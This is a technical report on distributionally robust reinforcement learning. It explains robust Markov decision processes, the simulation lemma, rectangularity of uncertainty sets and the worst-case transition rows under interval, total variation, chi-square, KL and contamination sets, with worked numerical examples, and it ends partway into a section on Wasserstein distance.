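# Distributionally robust reinforcement learning: optimising policies against a set of plausible transition models

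## Why a policy trained on one model can fail in another

Distributionally robust reinforcement learning is a way to choose actions when nobody knows exactly how the world will respond. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from rewards, the goal is to find the behaviour that earns the most reward under one model of the world. The robust version uses a set of plausible models, and the goal is to find the behaviour whose worst result across the set is best. The idea developed in operations research and starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical description of repeated decisions with random outcomes.

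### The Markov decision process

At each step of a Markov decision process (MDP), the decision maker observes the current state s, picks an action a, moves to a random next state s′ and receives a reward r(s, a, s′). The process is called "Markov" because the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The transition kernel P is the table of these probabilities. It has one row for each state-action pair, and the entry P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to s′ after taking action a in state s.

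A discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, determines how much future rewards count by giving a reward t steps ahead the weight γ^t. The quantity 1 − γ can also be interpreted as the chance that the process stops at each step. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the largest possible discounted total is 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Its value function gives the expected discounted sum of rewards from each starting state. The best achievable value V satisfies the Bellman equation, in which the sum runs over the possible next states:

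V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

In words, the value of a state is the expected sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state, under the best available action. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes (Grand-Clément, 2026), proves that applying the right-hand side repeatedly, from any initial guess for V, shrinks the distance to the solution by at least a factor γ each time, so there is exactly one solution. It also proves that taking a maximising action in every state gives a policy that is optimal from every starting state and needs neither memory nor randomness. But the equation takes the transition model P as given.

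A delivery vehicle at a depot can take two routes to a customer. The fast route has value 10 unless an accident blocks the road, which happens with probability 0.1 and reduces the value to 0, so its mean value is 9. The safe route always has value 8. The depot is a state, the routes are actions, and the numbers are the values of the states they lead to, with discounting already included. The Bellman equation reduces to comparing 9 with 8, so the vehicle takes the fast route. If the true probability of a blocked road is q, the fast route is worth 10(1 − q), which exceeds 8 only when q is below 0.2. The choice is therefore correct if the estimate of 0.1 is roughly right.

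### Where the kernel comes from, and how it goes wrong

Transition probabilities are usually estimated from counts. Suppose the firm has records of 20 trips on the fast route and found the road blocked on 2 of them. The estimate of q is 0.1, but an exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.32, and the break-even point of 0.2 is well inside it. With 10 blockages in 100 trips, the estimate is the same but the interval narrows to roughly 0.05 to 0.18. A realistic problem has a row of transition probabilities for every pair of state and action, and rows that the data seldom visit stay poorly estimated even when the dataset as a whole is large. Delage and Mannor (2010) observe in *Percentile optimization for Markov decision processes with parameter uncertainty* that such uncertainty often makes a strategy's actual performance differ significantly from what its designer expected.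 Optimisation tends to make the shortfall worse, because among many policies with noisy value estimates, the one with the highest estimate is more likely than the others to be ranked too high because of an error in its favour.

Developers can get round the shortage of data by running a million simulated deliveries overnight, but the estimate of q then converges on the simulator's blockage rate, which may differ from the rate on the road. If the programmers left out school traffic, more simulated trips will not correct the error. Sampling error and simulator error can also occur together. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes this for formal verification, the field that checks systems against mathematical specifications. The full model is often too large to build, so engineers estimate its probabilities from samples.

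The environment can also change after training, so a kernel that was exactly right becomes outdated when roadworks begin or customers move. This error is the hardest of the three to quantify, because confidence intervals from old records only measure uncertainty about the old environment and cannot be used to estimate how far the new one will differ from it.

### How small errors compound

Measuring how much worse a policy performs under a different model requires a distance between two rows of a transition kernel, each of which is a distribution over next states. The usual choice is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. It equals the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. If a road is clear with probability 0.9 under one model and 0.8 under another, the distance is 0.1.

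In the delivery example an error does its harm once. In a longer process it can do harm at every step, and a result called the simulation lemma bounds the total. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let every row of the model be within total variation distance e of the true row. Fix one policy and compare its value in the model with its value in reality. Over a single step, the model puts at most e of probability on the wrong next states. The values of any two states differ by at most 1/(1 − γ), so that misplaced probability shifts the value by at most γe/(1 − γ). The same error can recur at each later step, discounted by a further γ each time, and summing the series divides by 1 − γ once more. A policy's value can therefore shift by up to

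γe/(1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99 and an error of e = 0.001, this bound on the loss is 9.9 out of a possible 100.

That figure is a ceiling, and Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that it is a little too high. The usual proof lets the model misplace a fresh e of probability at every step, forever, which eventually adds up to more probability than there is. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the two distributions over states still overlap after t steps, and find that at least (1 − e) to the power t survives. Their bound, when the model has the rewards right, is

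1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − e))

and no smaller one holds in general. The case that attains it has two states. In one, the process collects a reward of 1 at each step and stays there for good; in the other it collects nothing, also for good. Let one kernel keep the process in the rewarding state with certainty, and let the other leak it into the empty state with probability e per step. The leak works exactly like heavier discounting. For γ = 0.99 the two formulas give the following, with the last column showing how many observations it takes to estimate the probability of a 10% event with a standard error of e.

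| Error e per transition | Original bound | Lobel and Parr's bound | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 90,000 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 | 900 |
| 0.02 | 198 | 66.4 | 225 |

The correction hardly matters for small errors. For larger ones, the original bound exceeds the whole scale and is useless, while the corrected bound still allows a loss of at least half the achievable value. An e of 0.001 is optimistic because few datasets contain 90,000 visits to every state-action pair.

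In most problems, the gap in value will be smaller than the bound. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proves the lemma using an exact identity, in which the gap equals the expected discounted sum of the one-step errors along the path the policy follows in the true world. Errors in states the policy never reaches don't add to the gap, and errors of opposite sign cancel. The gap can reach the bound only if every error has the same sign.

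So far the policy has been fixed, and only the prediction of its value has been wrong. Optimising on the model can also select the wrong policy. If the model's estimate of every policy's value is off by at most δ, the estimate for the selected policy may be δ too high and the estimate for the best policy δ too low, so the selected policy's true value is at most 2δ below the best. In the example with e = 0.001, this bound is about 18 points out of 100. In *Loss Bounds for Uncertain Transition Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes*, Mastin and Jaillet study the same situation, in which a policy is computed in advance from estimated probabilities and the system then evolves according to the true ones.

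In an example from Grand-Clément's notes, a process moves from a start state to either a good state, with reward 1, or a bad state, with reward 0, then returns to the start and repeats. Action 1 reaches the good state with probability p, and action 2 reaches it with probability 1 − p. If p is estimated to be 0.6, the optimal policy always takes action 1, and its predicted value is 29.8 with γ = 0.99. If p is really 0.4, that policy's value is only 19.9, while always taking action 2 would give 29.8. The policy repeats the mistake on every loop because it has no mechanism for detecting that the model was wrong.

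### Planning for the worst case

One response is to optimise the policy against a set of kernels instead of a single one. The estimated or simulated kernel serves as the nominal model, and the uncertainty set around it contains all the kernels considered possible. A policy's robust value is its expected discounted reward under the worst kernel in the set, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest robust value. Researchers often describe the problem as a game against an imagined adversary, also called nature, who sees the policy and picks the kernel that minimises its value.

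The worst-case principle is older than its use in MDPs. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald proposed judging a decision rule by its largest expected loss over all the states of the world under consideration. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived a similar rule, maxmin expected utility, from axioms about preferences. Their decision maker holds a set of probability distributions rather than one, and ranks each option by its lowest expected utility over the set. A person whose choices obey the axioms behaves as if following this rule.

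The rule compares the fast route's lowest plausible mean with the safe route's 8, even though a single fast trip can end with value 0. Suppose the firm knows the safe route well, so only q is uncertain, and uses the confidence interval for q as the uncertainty set. With 20 trips on record, q could be as high as 0.32, which gives the fast route a worst mean of 6.8, so the robust choice is the safe route. With 100 trips, the worst mean is 8.2 and the robust choice is the fast route again.

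If the true kernel lies in the set, the cautious policy guarantees the firm an expected value no lower than the robust value. But if q really is 0.1, the firm gives up one unit of value on every trip by taking the safe route.

A Bayesian would object that the rule ignores how likely each kernel is. With a uniform prior over q, 2 blockages in 20 trips give an expected q of 3/22, or about 0.14. The fast route is then worth about 8.6, so the Bayesian takes it, while the robust planner uses the same record and chooses the other route. The Bayesian choice is better on average if the prior is sound. The robust choice suits someone who has to promise a minimum, and it requires a set of kernels instead of a prior, though much of the difficulty then lies in deciding which kernels to include.

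### From 1973 to 2005

*Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities* (Satia and Lave, 1973), which Grand-Clément identifies as the first paper on robust MDPs, presented both a game-theoretic and a Bayesian formulation. For the game, it adapted policy iteration, a standard MDP algorithm that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. It covered an optimistic version, in which nature helps the decision-maker, and a pessimistic one, and used these as upper and lower bounds in the search for a Bayesian solution.

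White and Eldeib (1994), in *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities*, described each row of the kernel by a finite list of linear inequalities. These inequalities can express both statistical confidence limits and verbal judgements such as "a blockage is at least twice as likely in winter". Suilen and colleagues also trace the subject back to related models, including interval Markov chains in formal methods and bounded-parameter MDPs in artificial intelligence.

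According to Iyengar's *Robust dynamic programming* (2002), the early work did not explain how to construct the set of models, and solving the robust problem took at least an order of magnitude more computation than solving the ordinary one. The economists had justified using many distributions, but they also offered no way to select them and no efficient algorithm. Iyengar's report, published in a journal in 2005, and Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005) largely solved both problems. They built the sets from statistical confidence regions and used a robust Bellman equation, which takes a minimum over transitions inside the usual maximum over actions. This required little more computation than the ordinary problem. Nilim and El Ghaoui also tested the method on a path-planning problem, where the robust strategy had a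 much better worst-case expected travel time than the classical one. That advantage is unsurprising because the robust strategy optimises worst-case time, but it held even when they had only crudely guessed the level of uncertainty.

The word "distributionally" has more than one meaning in this field. In this report, the uncertainty is about the distribution of the next state, so a distributionally robust problem is a robust MDP. An older usage, which goes back to Xu and Mannor and which Grand-Clément retains, treats the transition kernel itself as random and places the uncertainty in the prior over kernels. For the delivery vehicle, this report's usage means uncertainty about q, while the older usage means uncertainty about which prior to place on q.

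## Independent and linked uncertainty across states

The robust Bellman equation adds the adversary's choice to the ordinary Bellman equation. It takes a separate minimum at every state, so the adversary can choose the worst transitions for each state independently. If the uncertainty set is sa-rectangular, the adversary also chooses separately for each action within a state, and the equation is

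V(s) = max over a of min over P of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

where P ranges over the rows allowed for that state and action. As with the ordinary equation, applying the right-hand side repeatedly leads to the solution. The independence of the adversary's choices makes the problem easy to solve, but it requires assuming that any combination of individually plausible transition distributions is plausible as a whole, which is often false.

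Errors in a transition model tend to share causes. If a robot simulator uses one friction coefficient and engineers set it wrongly, the transition probabilities are wrong in every state. Suppose the robot has to slide a crate down a ramp and then stop it on a ledge. Low friction helps on the ramp and hurts on the ledge, so let the ramp step succeed with probability p and the ledge step with probability 1 − p, where p lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The robot completes both steps with probability p(1 − p), which is at least 0.16. If an adversary can choose p separately for each state, it will choose 0.2 on the ramp and 0.8 on the ledge, and the guaranteed probability of success drops to 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. This worst case requires a rough ramp and a slippery ledge, although the engineers know that both have the same friction coefficient.

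### Linking the actions within a state

An uncertainty set is s-rectangular if it is a product over states. Each state has its own set of allowed transition tables, with one row per action, and the adversary may combine any table from one state's set with any table from another's. Grand-Clément, who credits the name to a 2013 paper by Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, gives an equivalent test. A set is s-rectangular if, for any two kernels in it, every kernel made by copying each state's transitions from one or the other is also in the set.

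The rows inside one table may depend on each other. Suppose the delivery firm limits the total error at the depot to 0.2, measured as the sum of the total variation distances for the two routes. The adversary can put all 0.2 on one route or 0.1 on each. An sa-rectangular set that allows an error of 0.2 on either route must allow it on both at once, so its worst case is at least as bad.

Because of this link, the best policy for an s-rectangular set may have to randomise, whereas for an sa-rectangular set some optimal policy picks a single action in each state. Suppose a flood will close exactly one of two roads out of the depot. A driver who always takes the same road may never arrive, but one who tosses a coin to choose gets through with probability one half, whichever road the flood closes.

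For a convex s-rectangular set, the robust Bellman equation is

V(s) = max over π of min over P of Σ π(a) P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

where π gives a probability for each action in state s, P ranges over the tables allowed for that state, and the sum runs over actions and next states. With an sa-rectangular set, the minimum can move inside the sum over actions. Each action then has a worst-case value of its own, and the policy picks the action with the highest one. With an s-rectangular set, one table has to serve for all the actions, so the adversary faces a trade-off between them, which a mixed policy can exploit. Li and Shapiro (2023), in *Rectangularity and duality of distributionally robust Markov Decision Processes*, give a sufficient condition for doing without randomness: each state must have one table that is the worst for every possible mixture of actions. The flood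 example has no such table, because closing one road leaves the other open.

The optimal probability of taking an action can be irrational. In a two-state example from Grand-Clément, with one unknown probability and γ = 0.5, the optimal policy takes action 1 with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73. This policy guarantees about 0.85, while always taking the same action guarantees 0. If a state's set of tables has dimension d, it is never necessary to mix more than d + 1 actions there, so two are enough when a single unknown number governs the state.

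Randomising has practical drawbacks. A hospital, for example, would struggle to explain to its doctors and patients why a random number decided a treatment. Randomising also helps only against an adversary that commits to a table before the coin lands. If the adversary could flood the chosen road after the driver had set out, the coin toss would be useless, and the sa-rectangular model would be the right one.

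### One example under three assumptions

In the good-and-bad loop from Grand-Clément's notes, action 1 reaches the good state with probability p and action 2 reaches it with probability 1 − p. The example shows how much the choice of uncertainty set matters. With γ = 0.9, reaching the good state every time would give a value of 0.9/(1 − 0.81) = 4.74.

| What the adversary may choose | Best guarantee | A policy that achieves it |
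|---|---|---|
| One value of p, either 0 or 1 | 4.29 | Toss a coin once, then use what the outcome reveals |
| One value of p, anywhere from 0 to 1 | 2.37 | Toss a coin on every visit |
| A separate probability for each action, anywhere from 0 to 1 | 0 | Any policy |

If p is either 0 or 1, one action always works and the other never does. A single trip reveals which one works, so the policy gets the first reward with probability 0.5 and collects all the later ones. Its value is 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.81/0.19) = 4.29. No policy can guarantee more, because any first choice is right for only one of the two values of p.

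If p can take any value from 0 to 1, the adversary chooses p = 0.5. Both actions then reach the good state half the time, so the agent has nothing to learn and every policy earns 2.37. If the two actions have separate probabilities, the adversary sets both to 0, and neither action ever reaches the good state.

The interval from 0 to 1 is the convex hull of the two-point set, meaning the set of all weighted averages of its members. Adding these intermediate values nearly halves the guarantee because it removes the chance to learn, even though each value is less extreme than 0 or 1. The robust Bellman equation gives 2.37 for both sets. For the two-point set, that is the best guarantee among policies that ignore the past, and a policy with memory can guarantee more.

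Wang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, examined 36 combinations of what the agent and the adversary may base their choices on, whether the agent may randomise, and the shape of the set. The equation holds in every combination for sa-rectangular sets, and for convex s-rectangular sets whenever the agent may randomise. Where it fails, they link the failure to the agent's ability to learn what the adversary has chosen. In the loop, if the adversary could reset p before every visit, past trips would be uninformative and the guarantee for the two-point set would fall from 4.29 to 2.37.

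The equation can also fail when the agent is not allowed to randomise. If the agent must choose a single action, the equation gives the loop a value of 0, because action 1 is worth nothing when p = 0 and action 2 is worth nothing when p = 1. But a policy that alternates between the actions guarantees 2.12, since no constant p makes both worthless. An organisation that cannot accept random decisions may therefore recover most of the benefit with a fixed schedule.

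The choice of adversary then depends on whether the true environment keeps one kernel. According to Wang and colleagues, a constant adversary suits an environment that is itself an MDP with the same states and unknown probabilities. If hidden variables affect the outcomes, the environment will appear to the agent to change with its history, so they recommend an adversary whose choices can also depend on history.

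### When the robust Bellman equation is correct

Grand-Clément proves that, for any compact (closed and bounded) uncertainty set, the equation gives the best guarantee over the set's convex hull for every reward function, starting distribution and discount factor if and only if that hull is s-rectangular. A convex set is its own hull, so the equation is reliable for a convex set only if the set is s-rectangular. For the two-point set in the loop, whose hull is an interval, the theorem confirms only that 2.37 is correct for the interval.

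The proof uses an intermediate property called simultaneous solvability. This property holds if, for any assignment of costs to transitions, a single kernel minimises each state's total cost over its actions, for all states at once.

- **If the equation is always correct, simultaneous solvability holds.** Set γ = 0, so that only the first step counts, and start in each state with equal probability. For any costs, one can adjust the rewards so that choosing all actions with equal probability is optimal in every state. The equation then gives the average of the separate worst cases. If that is the true guarantee, one kernel must attain all the separate worst cases together.
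- **If simultaneous solvability holds, the hull is s-rectangular.** Suppose it were not. Then some kernel P′ would lie outside the hull even though each state's part of it came from a kernel inside. A flat boundary separates P′ from the hull, which means that some assignment of costs makes P′ cheaper than everything in the hull. But simultaneous solvability implies that mixing parts of different kernels can never achieve a lower cost than the best single kernel, so P′ cannot exist.
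- **If the hull is s-rectangular, the equation is correct.** This is the standard result for convex s-rectangular sets.

The theorem is about the convex hull because points inside the hull do not affect the minimum of a linear cost. Grand-Clément's example is the four corners of a square plus its centre. The five points do not form a product set, although the four corners do. The centre is never the only minimiser of a linear cost, so removing it does not change the minimum.

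Applying the equation to a linked set in effect replaces the set with the smallest s-rectangular set that contains it. The result is still a valid lower bound, because the larger set includes every kernel in the original, but it may be far too low. In the crate example, it would be 0.04 instead of 0.16.

Linked sets can also lack a policy that is best from every starting distribution. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the process lasts one step and the same unknown p, between 0 and 1, governs two states, X and Y. In X, action 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 1 − p and 0 otherwise, while action 2 always gives −1. In Y, action 1 gives 0, while action 2 gives 1 with probability p and −1 otherwise. An agent that knows it will start in Y should take action 1, since p might be 0. If a coin toss decides the starting state, however, p = 1 is the worst case in X but guarantees a reward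 of 1 from action 2 in Y. Taking action 1 in X and mixing the two actions equally in Y guarantees an expected reward of 0.25, whereas taking action 1 in both states guarantees only 0. Among compact convex sets with at least two states and two actions, only the s-rectangular ones have a policy that is best from every starting distribution for all rewards and discount factors.

### Why general linked sets are hard

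An ordinary MDP is easy to solve partly because a policy's choice in one state does not restrict its choice in another. An s-rectangular set likewise lets the adversary choose transition probabilities in each state independently, so finding the worst kernel for a fixed policy is itself an MDP. If the set links these choices across states, evaluating a fixed policy can be NP-hard, even when the set is convex. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms.

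Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors that starts from the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether a round trip can visit each of n towns exactly once using a given set of one-way streets. Each town becomes a state with a single action, so there is only one policy. The reward is 1 in the starting town and 0 in the others. The uncertainty set contains every kernel that uses only existing streets and in which, for each town, the probabilities of arriving there from all the towns add up to 1. This arrival condition links the states, because a higher probability of reaching a town from one place leaves less for the rest.

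The adversary wants the process to return to the start as rarely as possible. Under the arrival condition, the process spends equal time in the long run in every town it keeps visiting, so the average return time is at most n steps. For a given average return time, regular returns earn less discounted reward than irregular ones. With γ = 0.9, returning every 4 steps is worth 1/(1 − 0.9⁴) = 2.91, while returning after 2 or 6 steps with equal probability is worth 3.04. The lowest possible value is therefore 1/(1 − γⁿ), and the adversary can achieve it only if the process always returns after exactly n steps.

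By a theorem of Birkhoff's, every kernel in this set is a weighted average of fixed routings, in which the process moves from each town to one destination and no two towns share a destination. If the process always returns after exactly n steps, each of those routings must be a round trip through all n towns. Deciding whether the worst-case value is as low as 1/(1 − γⁿ) therefore also decides whether such a round trip exists.

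The result concerns the hardest cases, and many linked problems have enough structure to be easier than that. The workable models either restrict how the errors combine or give the agent extra information about those errors.

### Sets built from shared factors

In an r-rectangular set, a small number r of factors drives all the transitions. Each factor i is a distribution w_i over next states, and every row of the kernel is a weighted average of the factors:

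P(s′ | s, a) = Σ u_i(s, a) · w_i(s′)

The weights u_i(s, a) are non-negative and add up to 1. The adversary picks each factor w_i from its own set, independently of the others. With 1,000 state-action pairs and five factors, it chooses five distributions instead of 1,000, and changing one factor affects every row where it has positive weight. The agent knows the weights and observes states and actions, but not the factors. Researchers working on reinforcement learning with linear features call sets of this form d-rectangular, where the weights are d known features of the state-action pair.

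Linking the uncertainty across states does not by itself make the problem tractable. If rewards can depend on the next state, evaluating a policy is NP-hard even with a single factor, as Grand-Clément shows. The optimal policy may also need memory. In one example in the notes, a process has two states, and the same unknown distribution determines the next state at every step. Action 1 gives a reward of 0 if the process stays where it is and −1 if it moves, while action 2 gives 1 if it moves and −1 if it stays. With γ = 0.9, the best policy without memory guarantees a return of −3.33. A policy that guesses the more likely state from one early observation, and acts on that guess from then on, guarantees −2.66.

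Both difficulties disappear if the reward depends only on the current state and action. The worst choice of w_i is then the one that minimises the expected value of the next state, and it is the same for every row that uses w_i. One kernel can therefore attain all the separate minima. The same conclusion follows from adding an intermediate stop for each factor. The process moves from a state to a stop with the known probabilities u_i, and from the stop to the next state with the unknown probabilities w_i. Only the transitions out of the stops are uncertain, and the adversary chooses them independently at each stop, so the enlarged problem is sa-rectangular.

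For such rewards, Grand-Clément proves that the guarantee over an r-rectangular set equals the guarantee over the sa-rectangular set with the same possible rows, so the link by itself does not make the policy less cautious. A factor that leads to poor states is bad whichever state the process comes from, so the adversary never faces the crate's trade-off, in which the same coefficient helps in one state and hurts in another. Any gain must come from estimation. Transitions from many state-action pairs carry information about the same few factors, so a given dataset may justify narrower sets.

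### Budgets on deviations, and k-rectangular sets

The "lightning does not strike twice" model lets the adversary depart from a nominal kernel at most k times along any trajectory, choosing each departure from an s-rectangular set around that kernel. The adversary chooses after seeing the agent's action, and the agent observes how many departures have already happened.

That count is all the agent needs to remember. Let V(s, b) be the value in state s when the adversary has b departures left, and let P̂ be the nominal kernel. For b of at least 1,

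V(s, b) = max over a of min { Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′, b) ], min over P of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′, b − 1) ] }

The adversary either follows the nominal kernel and keeps its budget b, or uses one departure to choose the worst available row. Once b reaches 0, only the nominal term remains. The method needs k + 1 copies of the state space, which is manageable for small k.

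In the good-and-bad loop, suppose action 1 always reaches the good state under the nominal kernel, but a departure can send either action to the bad state. Discounting makes early rewards the most valuable, so the adversary uses its whole budget of departures immediately. The guarantee is 4.74 with no departures, 3.84 with one and 3.11 with two, and it falls to 0 only if the budget is unlimited.

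This model requires the agent to be able to count departures. It can do so in this version of the loop, because the bad state is impossible under the nominal kernel. On the delivery route, accidents block the road 10% of the time even without a departure, so one blockage could be a departure or ordinary bad luck. The model is easier to justify where departures leave a separate trace, such as a fault report from a machine.

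A k-rectangular set generalises the budget to other kinds of link between states. Grand-Clément presents it for problems with a finite number of steps in which the process visits each state at most once. After each step, the agent sees the adversary's complete table of transition probabilities for the state just visited, which can rule out some kernels for the states still to come. The set is k-rectangular if, for any group of states, the tables seen elsewhere can lead to at most k different sets of possible transitions for that group.

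An s-rectangular set has k = 1, because seeing the table for one state never rules out options in another. A budget of K departures gives k = K + 1, one for each number of departures remaining. For a robot on a floor that is icy, wet or dry throughout, k is at most 4 if the three conditions give different tables in every state, because there is one set before the robot has seen any table and one for each condition afterwards. If friction can take any value in an interval and each value gives different tables, the number of possible sets is infinite and the method does not apply. When k is finite, adding the currently possible set to the state description makes the problem sa-rectangular, with up to k copies of each original state.

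This model assumes that the agent observes much more than it would in an ordinary robust MDP. A robot that takes one step on an unknown floor observes only whether it slipped, but the model assumes it learns the exact probability of slipping. The difference is small if ice always causes a slip and a dry floor never does. But if the probability of slipping is 0.6 on ice and 0.4 on a dry floor, one slip changes the odds that the floor is ice from even to only 3 to 2, so the robot cannot carry out a policy that relies on knowing the floor after one step.

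## Choosing the shape of the uncertainty set

Rectangularity determines which rows of the transition kernel the adversary may choose separately. The shape of the uncertainty set determines which rows are available. With an sa-rectangular set, each use of the robust Bellman equation involves the same small problem for every state-action pair, which is to find the minimum of

Σ p(s′) · v(s′), where v(s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)

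over all rows p in the set. Here v(s′) is the value of landing in s′, and the set surrounds the nominal row p̂. With S possible next states, the ordinary Bellman equation needs only about S multiplications at this point. A general-purpose solver takes much longer to search over S unknown probabilities, and it has to repeat the search for every state-action pair at every iteration. Duality, a standard technique in optimisation, turns a constrained minimum into a maximum over prices attached to the constraints. For the common shapes a single price is enough, so one unknown number replaces S of them.

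The shapes differ most visibly in the worst-case row of transition probabilities they produce. Suppose a delivery can arrive on time (value 10, nominal probability 0.05), slightly late (9, 0.55) or very late (6, 0.30), or get lost (0, 0.10). The nominal mean value is 7.25.

### Probability intervals

The simplest set gives each probability a lower limit l(s′) and an upper limit u(s′). Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, a review of robust MDPs, trace it to Satia and Lave, who solved linear programs inside policy iteration. Sorting makes the linear programs unnecessary. Give every next state its lower limit, then hand out the remaining probability in order of value, starting with the worst state and filling each one to its upper limit until nothing is left. Sorting takes time proportional to S log S, only slightly more than the ordinary update. In dual form,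 the minimum is

max over α of { α + Σ l(s′) · max(v(s′) − α, 0) − Σ u(s′) · max(α − v(s′), 0) }

and the best α is the value of the state at which the probability runs out.

If every probability may move by up to 0.1, the worst row assigns 0.20 to a lost parcel, 0.35 to very late, 0.45 to slightly late and 0 to on time. Its mean is 6.15. Papers often call this an L∞ set because it limits the largest single deviation. It doesn't limit the total deviation, so many entries can shift unfavourably at once. Ou and Bi criticise sets of this kind for producing overly cautious policies.

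The limits can also be multiples of the nominal probabilities. Ou and Bi describe a set by Osogami in which no probability may exceed 1/α times its nominal value, so α alone fixes every limit. With α = 0.5, the chance of a lost parcel can at most double.

### Total variation

A total variation set contains every row within total variation distance σ of the nominal row. Many papers use the L1 distance, which is twice as large, so their radius for the same set is 2σ.

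The adversary has σ of probability to move and gains most by taking it from the best outcomes and putting it on the worst one. The algorithm is therefore as follows:

1. Sort the next states by value.
2. Take probability from the highest-valued state until it is empty, then from the next highest, until the total reaches σ.
3. Add all of it to the lowest-valued state.

With σ = 0.1, the adversary takes 0.05 from on-time deliveries, which empties that outcome, and 0.05 from slightly late ones. The chance of a lost parcel rises to 0.20 and the mean falls to 6.3. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give the dual form:

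max over α of { Σ p̂(s′) · min(v(s′), α) − σ · (α − min v) }

where α lies between the lowest and highest values. The best α here is 9, the value of the last outcome the adversary drew on. Capping all values at 9 lowers the mean to 7.2, and the penalty of 0.1 × 9 lowers it to 6.3.

The sorting step comes from Iyengar and again takes time proportional to S log S for one state-action pair. If rewards depend only on the current state and action, v ranks the next states in the same order for every pair, so one sort per sweep through the state space is enough.

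### Chi-square and KL divergence

The chi-square divergence adds up squared differences, each divided by the nominal probability:

Σ (p(s′) − p̂(s′))² / p̂(s′)

As long as the radius σ is small enough to leave every probability positive, the minimum has a closed form, which is the nominal mean minus √σ times the nominal standard deviation. The worst row multiplies each nominal probability by a factor that falls in a straight line as the value rises. In the four-outcome example, a radius above about 1.03 would make the probability of an on-time delivery negative. Capping the values at α, as in the total variation formula, corrects this:

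max over α of { mean of min(v, α) − √(σ · variance of min(v, α)) }

with the mean and variance taken under p̂. According to Iyengar, Nilim and El Ghaoui could solve the problem only without the requirement that probabilities be non-negative. His own method keeps the requirement, sorts the values and checks the candidates for α in turn, so its cost is also of order S log S.

The KL divergence of a row from the nominal one is Σ p(s′) · log(p(s′)/p̂(s′)), with natural logarithms throughout this section. For a radius δ, the minimum is

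max over λ ≥ 0 of { −λ · log Σ p̂(s′) · exp(−v(s′)/λ) − λδ }

and the worst row is proportional to p̂(s′) · exp(−v(s′)/λ). Bad outcomes become more likely and good ones less likely, by smoothly varying factors. A smaller λ tilts the row more strongly, and the same formula can be read as a measure of risk aversion. The best λ has no closed form, but bisection finds it by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. Each halving costs about S operations, and the number of halvings grows only with the logarithm of the required precision.

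At a large enough radius, the adversary can put all the probability on the worst outcome that p̂ allows. If that outcome has nominal probability 0.1, the required radius is log(1/0.1), or about 2.3. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) extends this to a whole MDP. Once the radius reaches log(1/p), where p is the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model, the robust problem becomes a search for the policy whose worst possible path is best. The nominal probabilities then matter only in determining which transitions are possible.

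Uncertainty sets with the same radius but different shapes can produce policies that differ in caution. The KL divergence never exceeds the chi-square divergence, so a chi-square set lies inside the KL set of the same radius. The smaller set gives the adversary fewer transition models to choose from, so the resulting policy is, if anything, less cautious. Iyengar, however, calls the chi-square set a conservative approximation when proposing it as an easier substitute for the KL set.

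### Contamination

In a contamination set, the next state follows the nominal row with probability 1 − ρ, and with probability ρ the adversary picks it. The adversary always picks the worst state, so the minimum is

(1 − ρ) · Σ p̂(s′) · v(s′) + ρ · min v

This is the cheapest of the shapes, because it adds only the search for the lowest value to the ordinary update.

The table shows the worst rows for the four outcomes, with each radius chosen so that the mean falls to 6.3.

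| Outcome (value) | Nominal | Total variation, 0.1 | Chi-square, 0.116 | KL, 0.050 | Contamination, 0.131 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time (10) | 0.050 | 0 | 0.033 | 0.036 | 0.043 |
| Slightly late (9) | 0.550 | 0.500 | 0.433 | 0.443 | 0.478 |
| Very late (6) | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.346 | 0.325 | 0.261 |
| Lost (0) | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.188 | 0.196 | 0.218 |

Total variation and contamination put all the added probability on lost parcels. Under chi-square and KL, very late deliveries also become more common.

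The drawback of contamination's simplicity is that it can shorten the planning horizon without teaching the policy to avoid any particular danger. Suppose rewards depend only on the current state and action, and ρ is the same everywhere. The adversary then contributes the same constant, γρ · min V, to the robust Bellman equation for every action in every state, so it can't affect which action is best. The robust policy is the ordinary optimal policy for the nominal model with the discount factor γ(1 − ρ). With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.01, the new factor is 0.9801, which cuts the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 50.

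### Wasserstein distance

None of these sets takes into account which states are similar. Suppose a model predicts that a robot will move to a certain cell of a floor grid, with one hole a single cell away from it and another ten cells away. If the model is slightly wrong, the robot could easily land in the near hole but is unlikely to land in the far one. Total variation treats shifting a given amount of probability from the predicted cell to either hole as an equally large error.

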